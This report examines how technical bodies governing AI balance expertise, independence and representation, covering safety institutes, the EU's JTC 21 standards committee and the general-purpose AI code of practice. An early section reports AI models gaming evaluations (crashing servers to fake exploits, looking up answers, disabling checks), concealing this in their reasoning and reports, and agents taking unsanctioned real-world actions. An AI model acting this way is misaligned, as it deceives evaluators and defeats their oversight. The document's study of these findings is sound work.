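# Expertise and Participation in the Technical Bodies That Govern Frontier AI

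## Why expert bodies struggle to be both knowledgeable and open

A technical body is a committee, panel or institute whose authority comes from specialist knowledge rather than election. Governments have long relied on such bodies in medicine, pollution control and finance, and more recently for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. EU law regulates these as general-purpose AI models, some of them with "systemic risk". Members need to understand the models in detail, but most people who do work for the companies that build them. A small group of experts who serve together for years can also become closed to outsiders. Rules about who may join a body, how long they may stay and where they may work afterwards are meant to address both problems, but a rule that eases one often makes the other worse.

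Three kinds of body do most of this work. One is the standards committee, which writes technical documents that set out how to do something, such as assess the risks of an AI system. Its members come mostly from companies, with some from universities, public agencies and campaign groups, and their employers usually pay for their time. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a standard can acquire legal weight. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The people who decide the wording therefore decide much of what firms must do in practice to meet a legal duty.

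A scientific panel assesses what the evidence supports, and how strongly, and gives advice. Its members are mostly researchers who serve part-time alongside their main jobs. Some panels can also draw a regulator's attention to a particular model.

A safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a government unit whose own staff test advanced models and research their risks. Its US counterpart is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has been renamed twice. According to NIST's official description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, and help industry develop voluntary standards. The description also makes the centre industry's "primary point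 of contact" in the US government, but gives it no power to stop a release. Under voluntary agreements, access to an unreleased model depends on the consent of the company that built it.

### What judging a frontier model takes

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can make it do. A score means little until somebody has checked how the model got it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, is a frank account of such checking, published by the US centre, then called CAISI, which searched its old test logs. One internal test asked a model to exploit a specified security flaw on a server. In some runs the model crashed the server by cruder means, and the automatic grader recorded a success. At least 4.8 percent of the logs for that test contained such a false success. On two public benchmarks, or standard sets of test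 tasks, models looked up answers online or disabled checks in the code, and the lower bounds ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

Hamin and Edelman call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what the testers intended to measure and what they built. NIST's *Background* to the study explains that, for this purpose, it does not matter whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because a score won by a shortcut no longer measures the skill.

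Repairing the tests took judgement. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) gives the old instructions for the server test, which forbade the model from looking up any further details of the flaw. Read strictly, that also ruled out downloading the target's source code, which human security researchers often do. The new rule allows the source code but forbids published attacks, because an overly strict rule hides what a model could do in real use and a loose one allows shortcuts. CAISI faced the same problem with internet access, and decided to run coding tests fully offline but let models in cyber tests install software and reach a list of approved sites. By reading other evaluators' transcripts, its staff also discovered that CAISI had been running one popular coding test with internet access while others ran it without.

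A model may score low on a cyber evaluation because the testers used too little computing power. UK AISI warned of this in July 2026 and added that the most informative evaluations may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Later that month, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and their written reasoning often contained no sign of it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1 percent for one of them, GPT-5.4. That rate is not directly comparable with CAISI's, which counts only successes that came from cheating.

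A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use, and its answers alone may not reveal this. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, argued in May 2026 that testers need "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings. UK AISI already runs tests with the open internet available and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. The report discloses that agents under test in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, so testers must also know how to contain what they are testing.

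Developers have a head start because they train the models and own the equipment. During training, they encountered the models' tendency to exploit loopholes, which badly designed tasks reward. Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that industry's control of data, computing power, expertise and funding makes critical AI research hard to do without industry involvement. Policymakers who recognise the limits of their own knowledge turn to people who know more, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying the expertise have interests of their own.

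People outside the frontier companies can evidently learn to evaluate models well. NIST credits several earlier discoveries of cheating to outsiders, including the non-profit evaluator METR and the data company Scale AI, which found that blocking one website that hosted many benchmarks cut models' performance by about 15 percent. But skill alone does not give outsiders access to unreleased models, their training data or their internals. Part of the shortage is therefore a lack of access, which no rule about membership will fix.

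### Depth, representation and independence

People who call for a "balanced" or "inclusive" expert body tend to conflate three different aims. Depth of knowledge means that members understand what they are judging well enough, for example, to tell a crashed server from a successful break-in. Representation means that the membership covers the countries, disciplines and groups that the decisions affect. Independence means that members have no stake in pleasing the industry and do not depend on it for their next job or for information.

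Making a body more independent or representative can reduce its expertise. If it bars anyone who worked for a developer in the past two years, it becomes more independent but loses the people who know how the current models were built. If it gives every country a seat, many seats go to countries with no frontier developer, and the share of members with hands-on experience will probably fall. Hiring directly from developers raises that share but makes the body less independent and less representative. These aims do not always conflict. A hospital doctor on an AI panel adds a discipline and also knows things few engineers do about what happens when a model is used in patient care.

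Wide participation lets people speak, but it gives nobody inside a technical body a reason to act on what they hear. It does not make the body independent, though it is the measure people most often mistake for independence. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how, in 2003, the US supervisor of national banks proposed to override more state law on the banks' behalf. The proposal received over 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed it. The supervisor adjusted some details and kept the core. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia and concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns.

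### How capture works

Capture occurs when a public body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees, through material reward, control of information or a shared outlook. Most accounts start with the economist George Stigler, although his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state can use its power to compel, which firms lack, to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. An industry that wants these favours offers a political party votes and resources in return. Voters rarely stop the bargain, because each loses only a little and learning about it would take more effort than the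 loss is worth.

Stigler's neatest evidence comes from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks threatened railways most on short hauls. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were tighter where rail hauls were shorter and looser where farms had many trucks. A similar analysis of occupational licensing gave weaker results, and Stigler admitted that over half the coefficients were statistically insignificant. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article's practical advice has lasted better. Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners and proposed to reward them "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers", the transport firms they regulated. For an expert on a technical body, the relevant rewards are fees, research money and the next job.

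*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how an open process can let well-funded parties dominate what an agency hears, without any reward to officials. US agencies must consider everything that anyone submits on a proposed rule, and the law gives participants no reason to be brief. Well-funded parties supply technical detail through comments, letters, meetings and petitions. Poorer groups cannot keep up with the reading and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from those who remain. Wagner stresses that this can happen even where officials are determined to resist pressure, and even where the dominant parties have no plan to manipulate anyone. Wagner's suggested remedies include panels of citizens and scientists to widen what an agency attends to.

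Such panels are exposed to a subtler influence, which Kwak calls cultural capture. Regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. The psychology behind this comes from experiments. In one, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and those players received better offers in an unrelated bargaining game. The evidence from regulation is mostly anecdote. Kwak tells of a bank executive who mistook a visitor from the bank's other regulator for a consumer-protection official. "No, I'm one of you," the visitor replied. Cultural capture is hard to prove because an official who shares the industry's view may have reached it on the merits, as Kwak (2016) fully conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

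*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It drew on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, before the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Interviewees described agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, the management of information in nine, and status and the media in seven each. Only one raised Wagner's concern that companies overwhelm regulators with information. More complained that companies withheld it, for instance about training data. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. They feared weak rules, or none, more than the kind Stigler described, which keep out new competitors. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose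 models at the time, and the study recorded their perceptions of industry influence without measuring it directly.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations carried 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This is weaker evidence against Wagner than it first appears, because Wagner's mechanism depends on volume and the comparison controls for length. The study also leaves out the calls and meetings.

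Birhane and colleagues sorted capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They say the study does not measure how much capture occurs. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from their own collection but in 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. The channels of influence are well documented, but nobody has measured how much they have changed AI policy.

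### The rules on membership

A term limit caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold a seat. This differs from a fixed term. A member with a three-year appointment that the appointing authority can renew any number of times has a fixed term but no term limit. A member who hopes for another term also has a reason to please whoever grants it.

Under compulsory rotation, a post or task must pass to someone else after a set time, but the person who held it can stay in the organisation. For example, a committee may have to change its chair every two years, or an inspector may have to switch to inspecting a different company.

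Staggered terms end on different dates. If a panel of twelve has three-year, non-renewable terms that all start together, every third year the panel consists entirely of newcomers. If four seats fall vacant each year instead, eight members have at least a year's experience even just after a changeover.

During a cooling-off period, a person who has left a post may not take certain jobs or handle certain matters. This is the usual response to the revolving door, the movement of people between a public body and the industry it oversees. It can keep a former official from joining a company, or a former employee from taking part in decisions about an old employer. A declaration of interest is a milder measure, in which members state the jobs, contracts, shares and other ties that might affect their judgement.

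Declarations of interest reveal shares and contracts, but they do little about the shared outlook Kwak describes. Term limits break up long-standing relationships, but they also mean that more people leave and need a new job, and in this field the likely employer is an AI company. Researchers have measured how the prospect of industry jobs influences patent examiners and financial regulators. A cooling-off period delays the move to industry, but the delay is hardest on people whose knowledge is fresh and valuable, and some of them will decline to serve.

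## The European committee writing AI standards

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Two private associations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), set it up in June 2021. Its standards for the Act cover high-risk AI systems, those used in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure. They do not cover frontier models, whose developers have a separate code of practice. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the high-risk rules apply to the tool.

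JTC 21 is still the best-documented case of who writes AI rules. A campaign group has counted its members, the European Commission has answered thirteen written questions about it, a trade union body publishes a newsletter on its progress, and the press has reported a dispute between its experts and the boards above them. Like the bodies that deal with frontier models, it also relies on company experts.

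### From the Commission's request to legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a reply of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request. It sent one for AI in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and an amended version in 2025. The requested standards cover subjects including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. They were due by August 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

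CEN and CENELEC consist of 34 national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and only these bodies vote. A company that wants a say pays to join the national body and sits on its "mirror committee", which follows the work of JTC 21. The committee agrees a national position, and a delegation presents it at JTC 21's plenary meetings. The delegates may not depart from that position.

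Five working groups, each chaired by a convenor, draft the standards. Their experts speak for themselves or their employers, not for their countries. They work by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no important party keeps up a serious objection. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not draft and have no vote.

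A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body without joining it, and the national bodies vote on the draft. The working group then deals with the comments, and the revised text normally goes to a second ballot, the formal vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and firms that follow the standard then have the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and national governments can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

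The Commission can refuse a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content while experts are writing it.

### Two counts of the same committee

The better-known count, from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, is 143 people. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for variations of the term "JTC21" and added people whom others had named in posts as members, plus a few from sources such as conference pages.

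| Group in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the list, while most European companies had one.

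In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire about participants' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform. In its reply, the Commission gave no response rate and no separate figure for any of the four groups, and admitted that it holds no official statistics. Two months before the questionnaire, it had acknowledged in writing to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

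Both figures could have been reported honestly. If the 29 people in the last row of the table, who probably include many officials, all belong to the Commission's four groups, those groups have 65 of the 143 people, or 45 percent. If only seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent on the questionnaire, the total would be 72, a majority. If all 24 did, it would be 62 percent. A self-employed consultant might well choose that description in good faith, whoever the clients were. The majority depends on including the 29, because without them academics, civil society and all 24 consultants would make up only 42 percent.

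The two methods also reach different people. A LinkedIn search finds those who advertise their membership, and a consultant has more reason to do that than a civil servant. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias, which seems too confident. The Commission had told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the search missed at least about sixty people. If none of them came from industry, the share of companies and consultancies would drop below 40 percent. The questionnaire describes only the people who answered it, and a survey on inclusiveness from a task group led by a trade unionist may have appealed most to those who cared about the subject. Either bias would widen the gap between the two figures.

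Better evidence, which does not depend on LinkedIn, comes from the few national bodies that publish the membership of their mirror committees, where countries decide how to vote. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the seats in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Civil society holds 4 percent of the seats in France and two of 89 seats in the United Kingdom. Three countries out of 34 are a small sample, though, and the working groups may be more mixed than the mirror committees.

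Membership counts also don't show how the work is divided. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. A multinational can also join several national bodies through its offices in different countries. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions and added that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that a company's expert would defend a comment made by a colleague from the same company in another country's delegation. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to the same investigation.

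Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because the membership list on the internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are working for. The code of conduct, quoted in full in the Commission's reply, also says that participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes may not reveal anyone's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the rule without these limits, as a flat ban.

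### What a seat costs

Membership fees are a small part of the expense. Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel bills, and the work takes years. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months, in a process where some other participants had twenty years' experience.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) set out its position in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation to committee officers. ETUC called the business model "pay to play". A company recovers what it spends because it must comply with standards to sell its products, whereas a trade union has no such return. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. They have to cover everything from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines, as well as AI. Before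 joining a committee, ETUC asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years.

EU law tries to make up for this by funding four organisations, known as Annex III organisations after the part of the standards regulation that sets the criteria for them. The European Commission gives these yearly averages, which are for all standards work and not just AI:

| Organisation | Interest | EU grant per year |
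|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million. A June 2025 Commission evaluation concluded that EU money mostly offsets the costs these bodies incur. But their spending depends on what they can afford, and an organisation with 3.6 posts spends less than a company that sends people to several national committees. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, calls for adequate funding for small firms, unions and civil society.

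The grants let all four organisations join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, with the same rights there as other experts. The organisations can also attach a favourable or unfavourable opinion to a draft. Voters see the opinion during the ballot, but it does not count towards the result. ETUC calls the opinion "nice to have" but says it has "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. To influence the votes, ETUC would have to persuade the 34 national bodies one by one, and it does not have enough experts to send one to each.

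Some of these organisations hold influential posts. SBS convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are covered by some of the main standards under the request. SBS represents businesses, so its post does more to widen the range of companies involved than to reduce the overall influence of business. ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since its creation in January 2023, and ANEC now co-chairs it. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly observes. Other non-profit groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

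Large companies did not get their way on the quality management standard. An expert on both the European and the international committee described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the editor of the European project. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained that the international standard dealt with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The Commission also found that the standard addressed risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

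The experts went through the text line by line and wrote a European standard, EN 18286, after a delay of more than a year. The companies' numbers and head start did not decide the outcome. The Commission's power to refuse citation probably mattered more than who sat on the committee, because a firm that wanted the presumption of conformity had little use for a standard the Commission would not cite.

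### October 2025: a smaller group takes over

By autumn 2025 the August deadline had passed. Slides published by the Council of the EU attribute the slow progress to the complexity and novelty of the standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts on the committee who had never drafted a standard before. At JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen that November, Commission officials put the delays down largely to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for the meeting, so attendance was evidently not the problem. People who understand AI and can also turn a legal duty into a testable requirement are much rarer, and admitting newcomers does not quickly increase their number.

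The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all the committees, intervened twice. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that on 30 September they postponed any new JTC 21 project that did not directly serve the Commission's request. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October, they asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote and go straight to publication if the public enquiry ballot was favourable.

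CEN and CENELEC (2025) defended the measures as exceptional, temporary and necessary to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They said they had consulted the Annex III organisations. The working groups would still receive each draft for information and final comments, they said, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

The change was larger than that description suggests, because most of the working group's experts could now only comment on a text that a few colleagues had finished. Ordinarily, the working group owns the text, and a serious objection from one of its experts can hold up the draft. Skipping the formal vote also limited what comments at the enquiry could achieve. The boards said that JTC 21 would deal with them in the *next* version of the standard, which it would start immediately after publication. Meanwhile, the Commission could cite the first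 version and firms could rely on it, with known objections still unanswered.

Choosing "already-active" experts protected knowledge and speed, but it also favoured those who could afford to be active in the first place, a group the EU grants are meant to widen. The boards did not say publicly how JTC 21 should balance the drafting group's membership.

The people leading the work objected within days. *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) called the decision unprecedented and reported strong opposition among the specialists. In a letter on 23 October, leaders of several of the standards asked for the consensus process to be restored, arguing that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the internal rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025).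 *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, says that the boards were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure and that the fast-tracked drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These subjects are awkward to leave to a small group because a choice of method can also be a choice about whom a system may treat worse.

The protest had some effect. JTC 21's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took their concerns into account. The boards did not withdraw the measures, and in Copenhagen the Commission supported them.

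Progress afterwards was uneven. The December edition of the ETUC newsletter reported that the group on risk management was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. It also reported that the cybersecurity team was rewriting its draft because the Commission had found that it needed so many improvements. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, shows that the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets, logging, transparency and human oversight were still under development in July 2026, nine months after the boards stepped in.

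The first harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management, published by CEN and CENELEC. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The working group under SBS had agreed its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, so the standard came from the ordinary drafting process. The drafting group was not necessarily a mistake, since the boards had picked out the most delayed drafts, and these might have been later still without help. But a year on, the sacrifice of consensus had not yet produced a standard that firms could rely on.

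The delays also led the Commission to propose, in November 2025, linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Under such a link, slow work by the committee would postpone the duties of the companies whose employees sit on it. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees had already suspected large technology firms of deliberately slowing the work, though they offered no proof.

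### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to treat JTC 21 more like one of its own expert groups, which advise on new laws under strict rules. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

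The European Commission answered that the rules for expert groups do not suit standards work. Members of an expert group must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would shut out every company that provides AI systems, and with them "much needed technical industry expertise". This is a strong argument against excluding companies but a much weaker one against disclosure, because a Microsoft employee who has to name their employer publicly can still draft standards. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards.

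In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this ruling does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It also said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet its own request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have secured "appropriate representation", and it is hard to see how officials can judge these reports without knowing who employs the experts.

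A more radical remedy would be for the Commission to write the rules itself, which the AI Act allows in the form of "common specifications". Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire, but the AI standards are the first to serve as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights. How much bias a system may have, or what level of risk is acceptable, is partly a political question. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that such decisions should not go to private organisations. Commission officials answer to elected politicians, and EU law gives the public a right to request their documents.

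The Commission replied that the standards process reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and that it was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it had enough in-house expertise to check the standards. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. However, reviewing a draft is easier than writing one, and a dozen people would be a small staff for the whole programme.

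In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards for all sectors, which would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications as a back-up. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and to increase smaller firms' participation.

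In a letter of 30 April to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent,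 and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The inquiry examined how the Commission supervises the process, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private associations such as CEN and CENELEC. It did not rule on whether companies dominate JTC 21. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so for now the two associations largely decide whether the public learns who employs the people writing the standards.

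## The European code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers the frontier models that JTC 21's standards leave out. JTC 21 drafts by consensus, whereas thirteen independent experts wrote the code and about a thousand people commented on it. The experts started in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline.

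Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the market, can sign the code and rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. It loses that benefit for any chapter it opts out of. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and prove its compliance some other way. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final text, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

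### How thirteen people wrote it

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the Act's rules on these models, ran the process. In July 2024 it invited organisations to take part and independent experts to apply to lead the work. It appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs from the applicants and divided them among four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

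The chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence, and geographical and gender diversity. Neither that statement nor the Commission's overview of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains which industry ties would have disqualified a candidate or mentions a cooling-off period for chairs who might later want to work for a provider. The early criticism, from three members of the European Parliament, was instead about the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

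Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and by then a public consultation had received almost 430 submissions. In each of the three rounds that followed, the chairs published a draft, the working groups met online to discuss it, and participants sent written comments. In the first draft, the chairs also included their unanswered questions, such as what should count as a systemic risk, in boxes beside the text. Anyone could read the drafts, whereas JTC 21's drafts are not open to the public.

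| Version | Published | Comments due | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Mid-November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | One of six systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Still a systemic risk, but the draft adds an optional list |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Moved to the optional list |
| Final code | July 2025 | None | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess |

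The weak point of this design is that a small number of people have to read everything. The European Commission reported that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. They published the second draft three weeks after comments closed, and admitted in its opening statement that, with so little time, they had concentrated on clarifications, essential details and proportionality. In its farewell message to participants, the AI Office counted 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and more than 1,600 responses from over 1,400 stakeholders, by the end of the process. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, reposted the message in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

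The message does not divide the 1,400 by type of organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl based on lobbying papers and insider interviews, gives a partial count. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Just over 30, including fifteen US companies, were listed for separate workshops with model providers. The other 350 or so included rights groups, academics, and European companies of all sizes. Providers therefore made up roughly one organisation in twelve, a far smaller share than companies have on JTC 21.

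### One risk and one duty, draft by draft

The first draft listed six systemic risks that signatories would have to assess, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft created a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then argued, in lobbying papers with identical wording, that discrimination belonged there. The chairs moved it in the third draft, so a provider would need to examine the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group that took part, objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

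Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a lobbying victory. The companies did get what they asked for, but the chairs may also have found the argument persuasive. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a crude hiring tool can discriminate on a large scale. But the chairs had read that definition before they wrote the first draft, and they still included discrimination. Lobbying papers and successive drafts show what changed and who wanted the change, but only the chairs could explain why they made it.

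Outside testing of models fared better. The first draft let companies use their own staff to evaluate models, but qualified third parties were to validate the key results, especially for the most severe risks. Outsiders, including academics and civil society groups, were also to do open-ended "red teaming", attacking a model to find unexpected weaknesses. Evaluators were to get enough time, computing power and model access to meet a scientific standard. An anonymous source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had pushed back against external evaluation, though far less than against the copyright rules.

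The duty to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to the company's own staff, survived with two exceptions. Signatories are exempt if the model is comparable to one already assessed as safe enough, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early and could not find any. A shortage of independent experts can therefore excuse a company from outside testing.

The chairs conceded more on copyright. Google and Microsoft complained that the early drafts would make them prove their own compliance. Between the second and third drafts, a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

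### The dispute over access

The campaigners complained mainly about the providers' workshops, where companies met the chairs in each drafting round, while everyone else had crowded online meetings. Participants in the online meetings submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. The European Commission said that participants could give spoken feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts can be true, because people could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes fell before the draft had come out.

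Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them that only minor changes were possible by then. Many of these groups had one or two people to follow the whole process.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". According to the Commission's own overview, however, providers were invited to the workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation", which contradicts his second claim.

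The Commission had a better defence for giving providers direct access. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) pointed out that providers are the main addressees of the code under the Act. Chairs who do not work for a developer also need somebody to tell them how developers test their models and what a proposed rule would involve. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not oblige it to do.

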